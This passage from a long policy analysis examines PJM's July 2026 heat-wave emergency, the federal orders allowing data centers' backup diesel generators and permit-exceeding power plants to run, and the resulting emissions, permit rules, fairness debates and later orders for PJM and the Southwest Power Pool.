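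Demand on July 2 was just under 1,000 megawatts below that level. It would have exceeded the equivalent scenario from the year before, which PJM (2026) put at 166.6 gigawatts in a readiness report for Pennsylvania regulators.

PJM's average temperature, weighted by each area's power use, reached an all-time record of 97 degrees Fahrenheit, and its combined measure of heat and humidity also set a record. Yet demand stayed slightly below the one-in-ten level. Dajewski said the holiday and "possible saturation" made the week difficult to forecast. Saturation presumably means that once air conditioners are running constantly, hotter weather adds little demand. If so, a similar heat wave away from a holiday might push demand higher, though perhaps not by much.

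PJM's summer study had found "no reliability concerns" at a demand of 169,128 megawatts. On July 2, demand was about 1,000 megawatts lower, but PJM still needed most of its emergency steps. The study's finding can't have meant that PJM could avoid those steps at that level of demand, since normal outages alone would leave it short of generation.

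## Pollution from backup generators and from plants running past their permits

PJM did not direct any data center to switch to its own generators in July, so the backup generator order caused little or no pollution. At most, some data centers may have started engines early after PJM's two warnings. But other generators that would normally have stayed off did run. On July 2 and 3, PJM called on customers whose generators may run only in an emergency. In addition, 94 power plant units kept running past their permit limits, as Wright had allowed in the companion order he signed on June 30.

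### Customers' generators in demand response

PJM reserves emergency demand response for customers whose generators are permitted to run only after an EEA 2 is declared. PJM declared one on Thursday, July 2, and another on Friday, July 3, which allowed those generators to run. Customers with an hour's notice then had to reduce their grid use for three hours on Thursday and almost six on Friday.

PJM's estimates of 6,113 and 5,037 megawatts for the two days cover all demand response, with no separate figure for generators. The nearest guide is a yearly count in PJM (2025), which reported about 2,270 megawatts of generators and batteries in PJM's demand response programs for 2024–25. About a quarter of that, or roughly 570 megawatts, had emergency permits, which equals 9 percent of the demand response PJM expected on July 2. The amount changes from year to year. PJM had counted 696 megawatts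 with emergency permits a year earlier, and the 2026 figure could be higher or lower.

Diesel engines made up 73 percent of the generator capacity in the 2024–25 count, and natural gas engines made up nearly all the rest. If the emergency group had the same mix, about 410 megawatts of it burned diesel. The diesel share was probably higher, because diesel is the usual fuel for standby engines.

The other three quarters, about 1,700 megawatts, did not have to wait for an EEA 2. These generators may well have burned more diesel than the emergency group, since there were more of them and they could have run for up to eight hours on July 2.

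Customers' generators used to play a larger part in PJM's demand response. Their capacity fell by close to half in 2016–17, which PJM attributes to a 2015 federal appeals court ruling. The court struck down federal provisions that had let emergency engines run for a limited number of hours a year in emergency demand response. Owners then had to meet stricter standards or stop taking part.

In August PJM looked at bringing some of these engines back. Baker and Helm (2026), in *DOE 202c Emergency Order Specified Resources*, told demand response brokers how to register customers' generators that could run only under a federal emergency order. Each generator would first have to be on the list of units the order covered. The resulting cut in demand could count toward the customer's commitment and, in some cases, earn emergency payments. PJM wanted to know how much generation this might add, so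 it evidently had no good estimate. Baker and Helm also said any generator already in the emergency or pre-emergency programs should be able to run without a federal order. The generators that ran as demand response in July therefore should not have needed Wright's waivers.

### Order 202-26-32 and the power plants

On June 29 Bryson wrote to Wright that some power plants would soon have to cut their output or shut down because of their permits, and that some had little permitted running time left. The permits limited sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, ammonia and wastewater, as well as the amount of fuel a plant could burn. Bryson asked Wright to let every generating unit in PJM's region run at up to full output despite these limits.

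Wright granted a narrower version in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-32* (2026). It covered only units on a list that PJM submitted, and PJM could run them only as needed to keep the grid reliable. PJM could add a unit by writing to the department, which could reject it. The order also covered the hours before PJM sent its notice, so a plant could exceed its limit before the department was notified.

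Bryson's letter refers to "the unit" on the list, in the singular, but the list grew quickly. According to the Department of Energy, PJM sent updates on each of the next five days, including one at 5:15 p.m. on July 2, three minutes before PJM ordered emergency generation. By July 9 the order had covered 594 units at 51 plants, with a combined capacity of about 20,400 megawatts, or 11 percent of PJM's generation. Dajewski listed plants' emission limits, and the plants' notices to PJM about those limits, among the week's challenges.

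Most of the units never needed the waiver. The 94 that did were at 17 plants and had a combined capacity of about 3,250 megawatts. Together they ran for 1,107 hours above their permit limits, according to figures their owners gave PJM. That averages just under 12 hours per unit.

PJM's summary does not name the 17 plants or give their fuel, output or emissions. The average unit was about 35 megawatts, so if large and small units ran for similar lengths of time, they produced at most roughly 38,000 megawatt-hours past their limits, assuming all ran at full output. The whole PJM grid used that much in about 14 minutes at the July 2 peak. Estimating the tons of pollution would require knowing which limit each plant exceeded and by how much. Exceeding a yearly allowance of hours, unlike exceeding an hourly limit on nitrogen oxides, doesn't necessarily make a plant's exhaust dirtier than usual.

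The order was due to expire on July 3, but on July 2 the department extended it through July 6. It let PJM use the listed units whenever PJM judged that it needed them to meet expected demand, while the backup generator order required PJM to be near an EEA 3.

### What diesel generators emit, and why heat matters

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), carbon monoxide, unburned hydrocarbons and fine soot that can travel deep into the lungs. NOx forms when engine heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. It irritates the lungs, and in sunlight it reacts with organic vapors from traffic, solvents and trees to form ozone, which can set off asthma attacks.

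Those reactions run faster in hot weather, and exhaust stays near its source when there is little wind. July 2 was hot and, by Dajewski's account, mostly sunny across the region in the late afternoon. The Maryland Department of the Environment (2017) reported that most stationary engines in the state burned diesel with minimal NOx controls. It said demand for them peaked when the air was already bad, so they added excess NOx "on the hottest and worst days for air pollution."

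PJM's July emergencies came mainly in the evening, when there was less sunlight left to make ozone, though some of the NOx from a generator running at 8 p.m. could still contribute to ozone the next day. After sunset, the air near the ground tends to mix less with the air above it, which can keep soot and nitrogen dioxide close to the people living nearby. Backup generators release their exhaust much nearer the ground than a power plant's tall stack does, and some in northern Virginia stand within feet of homes.

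Ozone readings from that week could not show how much these generators contributed, because monitors also pick up the effects of traffic, industry, ordinary power plants and pollution blown in from other states.

### A 100-megawatt data center on diesel for four hours

Most backup generators at US data centers meet the federal Tier II emission standard for diesel engines, according to Compute Law Blog, which puts the limit for larger engines at 6.4 grams of NOx and certain hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. The stricter Tier IV limit for large generator sets is 0.67 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, about 90 percent lower. Tier IV engines need a catalyst system that injects a urea or ammonia solution to turn NOx into nitrogen and water vapor, a filter that traps soot, and another catalyst that breaks down carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

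Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts and runs on its own generators for four hours. It uses 400 megawatt-hours, or 400,000 kilowatt-hours:

emissions = electricity used × emission limit

| | Tier II | Tier IV |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per kilowatt-hour | 6.4 grams (NOx plus hydrocarbons) | 0.67 grams (NOx) |
| Emissions over four hours | 2,560 kilograms, or 2.8 US tons | 268 kilograms, or 0.3 US tons |

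The Tier II figure slightly overstates NOx because it includes hydrocarbons. Actual emissions also differ from the standards. Barnes (2025) told a Pennsylvania advisory committee in *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* that emissions vary with engine load, so some permits use different rates for different loads. The Tier IV catalyst for NOx needs hot exhaust, so a generator releases more NOx in its first minutes and at low load. Over four hours, the warm-up makes little difference.

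By the same method, Tier II generators would have released about 20 tons of NOx and hydrocarbons if PJM had moved 1,000 megawatts of data centers onto them for the whole July 2 warning, from 5:32 to 8:20 p.m.

The estimate for the emergency demand response that PJM did call assumes that 570 megawatts of generators ran for the hours required of customers with one hour's notice on the two days. At the Tier II rate, they would have emitted about 35 tons if they all burned diesel, or 26 tons if 73 percent of them did. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because some customers probably delivered less than their full capacity and some engines may be older and dirtier than Tier II.

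### Federal limits on emergency engines

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) holds emergency engines to looser emission standards because it expects them to run rarely. Owners may run them for unlimited hours in a true emergency but for no more than 100 hours a year otherwise, according to *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley. In practice, data centers run their generators much less than that. Barnes put testing at about 10 hours a year per generator, mostly in runs of under half an hour. Three hours of emergency use would add nearly a third to a typical generator's annual running time.

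A generator that exceeds its non-emergency allowance can lose its emergency status and have to meet Tier IV standards. A data center that runs its generators on PJM's instructions still has power at its own site, and since the 2015 court ruling, a shortage elsewhere on the grid has been a weak basis for calling such a run an emergency.

In May 2025, EPA (2025) said that certain engines could run for up to 50 hours a year in non-emergency conditions to supply power, and presented this guidance as a way to keep power reliable for data centers. The allowance may be of little use to most of them, because data centers in areas with a regional grid operator cannot use it for demand response, according to a BackupPower AI analysis reported by Utility Dive. That rules out Virginia, Illinois, Texas and California, where many of the country's data centers are. Owners can reclassify their generators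 as non-emergency, but the generators must then meet stricter emission standards.

The EPA proposed another rule in July 2026 and took comments on it until August 21. The Sierra Club opposes the rule and says it would make it easier to silence communities' concerns about new pollution, according to CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). The proposal came too late to affect what ran during the heat wave.

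### Virginia's permit rules

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its rules would have mattered most if PJM had used the order in the Dominion zone. A January 2026 Inside Climate News story, *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*, describes two classes of generators. Tier II generators without added pollution controls can run only in emergencies, for up to 500 hours. Tier IV generators, and Tier II generators with added controls, can also run outside emergencies until they reach the emission limits in their permits. Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter told the outlet that data centers had about 10,000 generators statewide, of which only about 2,000 could run outside emergencies.

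Many sites have both Tier II generators and cleaner ones. In January 2025 guidelines, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality described an arrangement in which the spare generators are Tier II units used only in emergencies (Virginia DEQ, 2025). An operator can then run its cleaner units first.

Virginia has tried several times to define what counts as an emergency. An earlier proposal by its Department of Environmental Quality would have let data centers in Loudoun County run Tier II and Tier IV emergency generators whenever PJM had issued a Maximum Generation Emergency / Load Management Alert or a local warning about an overloaded line. That trigger would have been far looser than the one in Wright's order. PJM had such an alert in force on July 1, 2 and 3, 2026, and it issues the local warnings in northern Virginia on many ordinary summer days.

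A memo dated September 30, 2025 would have widened the definition of an emergency for Tier II generators to cover planned outages, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Should Not Loosen Rules* (2025) objected that construction or grid maintenance could then keep the generators running for days or weeks. DEQ now lists guidance on planned outages whose title refers to "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable events". A shortage that PJM had forecast days in advance might not count as such an event, which is one reason a data center owner would have wanted a federal order before switching to backup generators.

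On equipment, however, Virginia became stricter. DEQ took comments on tighter permit guidance until April 8, 2026, according to *State Proposals to Address Diesel Generators Use by Data Centers* (Zaragoza, 2026), a memo to Fairfax County's supervisors. The guidance took effect the next day. The state now presumes that new diesel generators at data centers need controls equivalent to Tier IV, even if they are only for emergencies, according to Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026). The guidance applies to permit applications that DEQ receives on or after July 1, 2026, a date that happened to begin one minute after Wright's order took effect.

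Applicants can try to rebut the presumption in the guidance, but the Virginia General Assembly passed a bill that would leave DEQ no discretion. *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2026) would bar DEQ from issuing a data center permit with looser limits than Tier IV equipment can achieve, also starting July 1.

Neither change replaces the thousands of Tier II generators already installed, so if PJM issues a Backup Generator Action in the next few years, most of the engines that start in Virginia will probably still be Tier II.

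### What the federal orders set aside

Both orders let generators exceed limits on emissions and running time during the emergency, as the Federal Power Act permits, but kept monitoring and recordkeeping rules in force as far as practicable. Neither changed the rules on what equipment a new generator must have. Only the power plants got an exemption from 30-day and 12-month averages. The Department of Energy had adopted that exemption in February, after a challenge to its Winter Storm Fern orders. Without it, a plant that used up its yearly allowance in July might have had to stay off in December.

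If PJM had used data centers' generators, state regulators might have learned little about it, because Virginia data centers do not have to tell DEQ when they start their generators. After the January storm, a DEQ spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the agency did not know how many had run. John McAuliff, a state delegate from Loudoun County, proposed a bill that would require data centers to notify DEQ and would require air monitoring nearby. Maryland regulators have more information because a 2011 rule requires demand response brokers to file yearly reports related to customers' engines.

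### Exposure near data center clusters

Damian Pitt, a professor at Virginia Commonwealth University, studied data center generators using the state's air permits. As of June 2025, the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) had issued 170 permits for data centers with generators, about 138 of them in northern Virginia. Pitt compared the generators' actual and permitted emissions with those of gas power plants and other large facilities, and looked at how much pollution reached neighborhoods near clusters of data centers.

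Pitt told Inside Climate News that in some neighborhoods the combined exposure was already comparable to that from Dominion's Possum Point power station, and sometimes higher. The generators had run for only 4 to 7 percent of the time their permits allowed, so using the permits fully would mean running them 14 to 25 times as much. The total emissions allowed under the permits far exceeded those of any gas plant in the region, especially for carbon monoxide and NOx.

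This study of exposure did not count asthma attacks, hospital visits or deaths. It covers a year of mostly routine testing, so it can't show the effect of a single evening of emergency running. It does identify who would breathe the exhaust. PJM's procedure for overloaded lines selects data centers by their effect on the overload, which in northern Virginia would tend to concentrate generator use in the same few neighborhoods.

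According to Blue Virginia (2026), a political blog, state regulators at DEQ say data centers account for a very small but growing share of northern Virginia's most harmful emissions. Pitt's finding is compatible with this, because a source can be minor in a region full of highways and still be the largest one on a particular street.

Existing permits would allow a large increase in pollution from backup generators. The Sierra Club counted 10,500 diesel generators at northern Virginia data centers, with a capacity of nearly 27 gigawatts, according to CleanTechnica. The group calculated that Amazon's permits alone would allow 4,200 tons of NOx, about as much as a mid-sized coal plant emits. Blue Virginia described an Amazon permit that lets 173 generators at one data center burn up to 10 million gallons of diesel a year. Operators ask for large allowances partly to avoid running out in a long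 blackout, so these figures are a poor forecast of what they will burn.

### The environmental objection and the reply

The Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026), published before Wright granted PJM's request, warned that data centers could run highly polluting generators without time limits or the protections in federal and state rules. The warning was roughly right about the limits on hours and emissions, but Wright kept the recordkeeping rules and allowed the generators to run only as a last resort.

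The center's longer-term argument is harder to dismiss. In Maryland, for instance, backup generators are exempt from the fuller review required of power plants because they are expected to run rarely. The center expected more requests like PJM's, because data centers were adding demand faster than anyone was adding supply. If emergency use becomes routine, that reason for the lighter review will no longer hold.

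In the June 29 letter about power plants, Bryson answered that without relief, homes, hospitals, military sites and water treatment plants might lose electricity. Wright similarly cited the risk to public health and safety if homes and businesses lost power. Losing air conditioning in extreme heat can kill people, particularly those who are old or ill. *This Summer's Weather Highlighted the Critical Role of Demand Response*, an account of an earlier summer by the industry group Advanced Energy United, relays a warning that blackouts during that year's heat could have been deadly.

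The 100 megawatts in the example would cover the electricity use of about 43,000 people at the forecast summer peak. If the only alternative were a four-hour blackout for those people at over 100 degrees, 2.8 tons of NOx would very likely be the lesser harm, even for a neighborhood next to the generators. But the people who breathe the exhaust and the people who keep their air conditioning may live in different places, and neither order offered the generators' neighbors any warning or compensation.

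The case for the power plant waiver is less clear, because PJM could use those plants well before it was close to blackouts. But PJM was short of generation on July 2. If all 94 units had been unavailable at the peak, outages would have risen from about 18,400 megawatts to 21,600.

Bryson's answer also assumes that data centers keep their existing equipment. Over several years, they have options besides running Tier II diesel generators or facing a blackout. *Bring Your Own New Clean Energy* (2026), a report from the Pennsylvania environmental group PennFuture, recommends that data centers use energy storage for backup where they can, and Tier IV engines where they install diesel. Batteries produce no exhaust, but running a 100-megawatt site for four hours takes 400 megawatt-hours, far more than data centers' current batteries are designed to supply.

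## Whether the order favored data centers over households

Two technology news sites drew nearly opposite conclusions from the order. On July 3, Hale wrote that Wright was moving data centers off the grid to free up power for home air conditioning. BGR wrote in a July 7 headline that data centers "get priority". Hale was more accurate about who would lose grid power first, because PJM planned to move data centers to their own generators before it cut off any household. But critics raised other complaints that don't depend on that point, and some of them are stronger.

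Hale's evidence was weak. The article quoted Wright calling reliable power "non-negotiable", but he was talking about Duke Energy's territory in the Carolinas, under an order that dealt with power plants. PJM's documents are better evidence. One purpose of the order, according to Bryson's June 27 request, was to avoid "residential load shed". According to WCCS Radio, PJM's board also called it "reasonable" for some data centers to switch to generators or cut their power use to prevent a larger outage for homes.

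### What the critics argued

BGR questioned whether data centers should have power at all when the region was close to an emergency, and objected to dedicated power, "backup or not", going to "largely unnecessary services". The order exempted hospitals, 911 centers and similar sites. By this argument, a data center training an AI model is not like those sites and should lose power in a blackout, as any home would.

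Elena Schlossberg, who runs a group opposing data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, objected to the exhaust, telling Wittenberg and Storrow, "Nothing says life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness like breathing in diesel fumes." The county had 33 completed data centers and 31 more on the way. State auditors found that a third of Virginia's data centers were within 500 feet of homes or schools. If PJM had used the order, people living near the generators would have breathed the fumes to keep the power on for people elsewhere.

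The Center for Progressive Reform criticized the earlier decision to connect data centers before there was enough supply for them. PJM had considered requiring new data centers without their own supply to cut their power use before emergency steps began, but its staff made this voluntary shortly before the heat wave. The center argued that this left residents with more data centers and no reliable way to power them. In this view, data centers get their advantage when they connect, because every other customer then shares the risk of a shortage.

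Abe Silverman, a former New Jersey utility regulator, also worried about growth. He told Wittenberg and Storrow that the grid should have enough generation for the week, but that data centers' projected demand would "dwarf" their current use. Neither he nor Schlossberg is quoted as saying that data centers would keep grid power while households lost it.

### Who would have lost grid power first

The table groups customers by when they would have to give up grid power under PJM's procedure for a regional shortage.

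| Customers | When PJM turns to them | Terms | July 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand response customers, including some households | First | They volunteer, and PJM pays them | The first had to cut their use by 1:30 p.m. |
| The general public | Around the same time | Voluntary and unpaid | PJM asked utilities to consider public appeals |
| Data centers with backup generators | After demand response and all available power plants | Compulsory, with payment unsettled | Warned but not directed to switch |
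| Everyone else, including most households | Last, through lower voltage and then blackouts | Compulsory and unpaid | Not reached |

Some households had to cut their power use before any data center had to. McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters that the customers who had to cut back during the July 3 call included residential users with contracts that paid them to do so. Those households had agreed to this in advance, while the order would have compelled data centers that had not agreed.

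In fairness to the critics, other households could have been asked to save power. PJM's procedure puts a public appeal before any switch to backup generators. At 5:36 p.m. on July 2, four minutes after the Backup Generator Warning, PJM issued a Deploy All Resources Action for the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones and told utilities to "consider the use of public appeals", according to its log. During the same heat wave, grid operators in New York and New England asked consumers directly to conserve, Storrow reported.

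Turning up a thermostat for an evening is a much smaller burden than losing power, and nobody enforces it. Still, PJM could have called on the data centers first, but left them until late because of Wright's last-resort condition. The order therefore protected data centers from being called on early, though they could still be called on before homes lost power.

### Keeping the servers on

In a blackout, a data center with working generators would keep running while the homes around it would lose power. The sequence of steps doesn't address this part of BGR's complaint.

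Shutting the servers down would not have helped households more than running the servers on backup generators. Either would have freed the same amount of grid power, and many of the generators can't send power to anyone else. The main benefit of a shutdown would have been cleaner air for the neighbors.

The case against the sites that would have stayed on the grid is stronger. PJM's procedure doesn't require a data center that refuses to switch to backup generators, or that needs more than 15 minutes to do so, to lose power before homes do. If the sites that could switch had not freed up enough power, utilities would have started cutting off customers while some data centers were still drawing from the grid. The local utility could have included those data centers in its cuts, but PJM's backup generator procedure didn't require it to.

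### What data center operators stood to lose

The industry publicly accepted the order. Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition said that using backup power would help keep "Americans and first responders" connected to the services they rely on. That is also an answer to BGR's claim that the services are unnecessary, since one data center may host both hospital records and a video game.

Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, called the orders "probably a win-win" in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026). Data centers would pay to run their generators, but they would help prevent an outage and avoid the bad publicity of continuing to operate during one.

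Operators face risks beyond the cost of fuel. They bought the generators to protect their own customers, and Value the Markets' *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy* reports that they had not expected to need them in this way. A site running on its generators is already using its backup, so if an engine fails, the site has to return to a grid that is short of power or drop some of its computing. Many data centers also rent space to other companies, so an operator could be liable to its tenants if a federal direction interrupted their service. In *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn told developers, landlords and tenants that contracts might need to address this risk more fully, now that the government could require the use of private backup power.

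Fuel supply matters more in a long emergency than in a single evening. A data center that runs its diesel generators to help PJM has less fuel left if it loses power itself, perhaps the same night. Operators disagree about how much backup they need. Nathalie Limandibhratha, a BloombergNEF analyst, said in Inside Climate News' *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* that some business leaders were considering 50 to 100 hours of on-site backup because the rules for large customers in Texas were changing.

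An operator that followed PJM's alerts on July 2 would have had more warning than the 15-minute deadline suggests. Demand response calls began at 11:30 a.m., six hours before the Backup Generator Warning. In its January notice, PJM had encouraged data centers to follow its alerts and cautioned that the last alert levels "can happen quickly" once demand response is in use. An operator that waited for a call from its utility would have had much less time to prepare.

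Communication may have been the bigger problem. In January PJM spokesman Jeffery Shields told Utility Dive that PJM was still working out who had backup generation, how fast they could switch to it and how they were connected. In late July Junbo Zhao, a power systems engineer at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that data centers and grid operators still had no dedicated coordination with each other. That same month, a group of data centers in northern Virginia abruptly switched to backup power on their own, taking about 3 percent of demand off the grid and disturbing its frequency. The sites could evidently switch fast, but PJM needed them to do it when asked and in the right amount.

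### Who would have paid

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), the July 3 extension, allows cost recovery but sets no price. If the parties can't agree on terms, the statute lets federal regulators set them, including compensation. PJM never directed a data center to switch to backup generators, so no operator had costs to recover under the order, and the compensation process went untested.

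In January, analysts at the research firm Capstone told clients that the new orders offered no revenue to encourage owners to take part unless they were already in demand response, Utility Dive reported. The analysts also saw no mechanism for grid operators to dispatch the generators, and they called the policy "a political tactic". PJM's June procedure provided a partial mechanism for dispatch but no revenue for owners.

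A large diesel generator burns about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so running a 100-megawatt data center for four hours would take about 28,000 gallons. At $4 a gallon, that fuel would cost roughly $112,000, or $280 per megawatt-hour. Wholesale power in PJM averaged $348 per megawatt-hour from July 1 to 3, so a data center paying the hourly wholesale price might have saved money by switching to its generators, before counting engine wear. A data center on a fixed rate would probably have lost money, though not much by the industry's standards.

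If PJM or the utilities spread the cost of any compensation across all customers, households would help pay data centers to run their generators, an odd result for an arrangement meant to put households first. But PJM pays factories and stores to cut back, and a data center operator could reasonably ask why it should do the same for free. The simplest reply is that data centers can join demand response too, if their permits allow it.

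Those permits are an obstacle. Most of PJM's data centers apparently can't use the EPA's 50-hour allowance for demand response, so to earn the money they would need to get cleaner generators or reduce their computing.

### Rules that make interruption a condition of connection

The July order applied to data centers that had connected to the grid without agreeing to disconnect from it. Texas and PJM have both considered setting terms for disconnection before data centers connect.

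Texas had already enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, which covers customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during load shedding. The law also allows ERCOT, after reasonable notice, to have utilities require large customers with backup generators to run them or use less power, and these customers know the terms before they build.

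A law like this would probably have changed little in PJM on July 2. PJM never reached load shedding, so no utility would have used the cutoff equipment, and very few data centers would have connected recently enough to have it. The law would have mattered more if PJM had gone one step further, to load shedding, and a data center had refused to switch to its backup generators. Even then, PJM might have needed Wright's order for relief from federal limits on the generators. ERCOT obtained a backup generator order in January 2026, seven months after Texas passed its law.

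PJM's first proposal, in August 2025, was more demanding. It would have created a class of "non-capacity-backed load" for new customers of 50 megawatts or more. These customers would not have had to pay for capacity, the supply PJM secures in advance, but they would have lost power before other large customers in an emergency. The Data Center Coalition opposed the plan, and PJM revised it within weeks, according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15*. So the industry accepted occasional orders to use its generators but resisted permanently lower priority for power.

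PJM returned to the idea after the heat wave, asking federal regulators on August 13, 2026, to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS) for new large customers that don't bring their own power supply. The service would start on June 1, 2027, and apply to customers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. PJM would assign cuts in electricity use to zones, and states and local utilities would decide how individual customers made them.

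The main difference from the July order is that PJM would call on these customers earlier, before pre-emergency demand response. Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, described this as a step "prior to impacting existing customers", Power Magazine reported. On July 2, PJM would have called on them before 11:30 a.m. instead of sometime after 5:32 p.m.

| Rule | Who would have to leave the grid or cut use | Likely effect if it had applied on July 2 |
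|---|---|---|
| Wright's order | Data centers able to switch within 15 minutes, as a last resort | One warning, no switch |
| Texas's 2025 law | Large customers, with cutoff equipment only at new sites | Little, because PJM did not reach load shedding |
| PJM's 2025 proposal | New large customers without capacity, before other large customers | Cuts at new sites during the emergency |
| IRAS | New large customers without their own supply, before demand response | Cuts at new sites from late morning |

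IRAS would have needed about 122 data centers drawing 50 megawatts each to replace all the demand response PJM expected on July 2. It would not apply to the data centers already operating in northern Virginia, where the overloaded lines were. Some new ones would also be exempt, because PJM would exclude customers covered by a separate auction for new power supplies. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, reported on September 30 that PJM had delayed that auction after federal regulators approved only part of its plan.

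IRAS also comes closer to what BGR wanted, perhaps by accident. The American Public Power Association describes it as reducing or transferring data centers' demand, so a site could still use its own generators if its permit allowed. But PJM would call on it before an EEA 2, and many diesel generators with emergency permits can't run that early. Without a federal waiver, a data center that had only those generators would have to turn off some servers while homes nearby kept their power.

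## July to December 2026: repeated orders in PJM and elsewhere

The order behind the July 2 and 3 warnings expired on July 7. Six days later PJM asked for another. By mid-October the Energy Department had issued eight new orders covering backup generators: four for PJM, two for the Southwest Power Pool and two for Duke Energy in the Carolinas. There is no public report that any grid operator used one of them to move a data center onto its own generators.

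### The second July heat wave

In June PJM had written separate letters about backup generators and power plant permits. On July 13 Bresler combined the two requests. He expected demand to peak at about 162,700 megawatts on Wednesday, July 15, almost exactly the same as the July 2 peak. He warned that PJM might miss its day-ahead reserve requirement, call on demand response and recall exports.

In the part on backup generators, Bresler asked for less than in the June letter. He no longer asked Wright to let utilities disconnect large customers, only to let them take "lawful actions" and help customers start their generators. He also left out the 50-megawatt threshold and the explicit request for authority in local emergencies, and instead used the last-resort wording of Wright's order.

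Wright signed Order 202-26-35 the next day. According to the Department of Energy, it ran from 11:59 p.m. on July 14 to 11:59 p.m. on July 21. PJM liked having a single order, which Dajewski (2026) listed among the event's successes in *July Hot Weather Operations*.

Demand peaked on July 15 at an hourly average of 159,021 megawatts, about 3,700 below Bresler's forecast. PJM declared an EEA 1 for July 15 and another for July 16, but did not call on demand response or issue a Backup Generator Warning. The fastest reserves had to respond on July 21, the last day of the order, but only for eight minutes.

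PJM had reported nearly the same peak, about 159,400 megawatts, for July 3, when it reached EEA 2 and warned data centers in the Dominion zone. But demand response had probably lowered the July 3 figure by about 5,000 megawatts, so customers wanted noticeably less power on July 15. It was also cooler in Virginia, where Richmond reached 93 degrees instead of 98. PJM issued 19 local warnings about possible overloads from July 14 to 17, compared with 68 during the first heat wave. Dajewski's review mentions no cuts to exports this time.

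Wildfire smoke from Minnesota and Canada drifted over the region from July 15 to 17. It reduced solar output, but it also kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the day-ahead forecast, which reduced the need for air conditioning. Dajewski doesn't say which effect was larger. The smoke probably explains some of the gap between the forecast and the actual peak, so PJM may have been a little lucky.

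Between 15,200 and 17,700 megawatts of generation was out of service, again more than usual for summer. PJM did use the other half of the order, a permit waiver that covered 609 units at 58 plants, and 23 of them ran past their limits for a total of 692 hours.

| | June 29 to July 5 | July 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Units that ran past their permit limits | 94 | 23 |
| Their combined capacity | About 3,250 MW | About 5,470 MW |
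| Hours past the limits | 1,107 | 692 |
| Rough maximum output past the limits | 38,000 MWh | 165,000 MWh |

The last row again assumes full output and similar running times. On that basis, the milder heat wave involved about four times as much generation outside permit limits, because the units were much larger on average. Some of that generation occurred on days when smoke had already made the air unhealthy.

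### The Southwest Power Pool

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) operates two areas and balances electricity supply and demand separately in each. The eastern one stretches from North Dakota to Texas and Louisiana, and the western one covers parts of seven states, including Colorado, Utah and Arizona. On Monday, July 20, the western area ran short of power faster than PJM had on July 2.

Montalbano (2026) gives the timeline in *Southwest Power Pool narrowly avoids blackouts*, an article for a Colorado think tank that favors fossil fuel plants. SPP was at EEA 1 by 4:38 p.m. Central time, and 29 minutes later it was at EEA 3. A 250-megawatt coal plant had gone offline as solar output was falling and demand was peaking. A utility in northern Colorado asked its customers to use less power until 9 p.m. SPP returned to EEA 2 and then EEA 1 in the early evening, and ended the alert by about 10 p.m.

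The order came too late to help. According to its text (Department of Energy, 2026), it took effect at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, nearly six hours after SPP declared the EEA 3. SPP therefore had no order in force when it reached the alert level at which Wright's orders allow the use of backup generators.

In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026), published four hours before the order expired, Wright instead said the administration "is tapping into an abundant supply of unused backup generation". There is no evidence that SPP directed any backup generators to run.

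SPP apparently had another emergency between the first order, which expired on July 21, and the next, which began on July 26. It was back to a routine advisory by July 22, but S&P Global reported that it ended an EEA 2 in the western area on July 24.

The second order, the Department of Energy's *Southwest Power Pool, Inc. Order No. 202-26-37* (2026), covered both areas through August 3. SPP had asked for it verbally. The order's description of the request mentions data centers, including those of the largest cloud companies, and other large industrial and commercial sites. On July 27, demand across SPP reached at least 56,553 megawatts, above the 2023 record of 56,184. SPP spokesperson Seth Blomeley said that day that SPP had not dispatched any generation under the order and was still working out which resources could help.

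Blomeley expected conditions to improve later that week, but Wright extended the order for the western area from August 4 to August 10. The Department of Energy's *Southwest Power Pool, Inc. Order No. 202-26-37A* (2026) cited only one current precaution, an advisory due to end at the start of August 6, several days before the order did.

Unlike PJM's early July extension, the two July orders for SPP also excluded backup generators' emissions, hours and fuel from limits based on rolling averages. The August extension mentions only their emissions, so an owner with a cap on running hours might again have had to count hours run under the order.

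### September in PJM and the Carolinas

PJM made its next request on September 1, and Wright granted it the same day. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), the order again combined permit relief with last-resort authority over backup generators, and it ran through September 8.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Hot Weather Operations Update* (2026) puts the September 1 peak at 152,518 megawatts. PJM called pre-emergency demand response in five zones: BGE, Pepco, Dominion, AEP and ComEd, which covers northern Illinois. The next day, storms kept demand well below the forecast.

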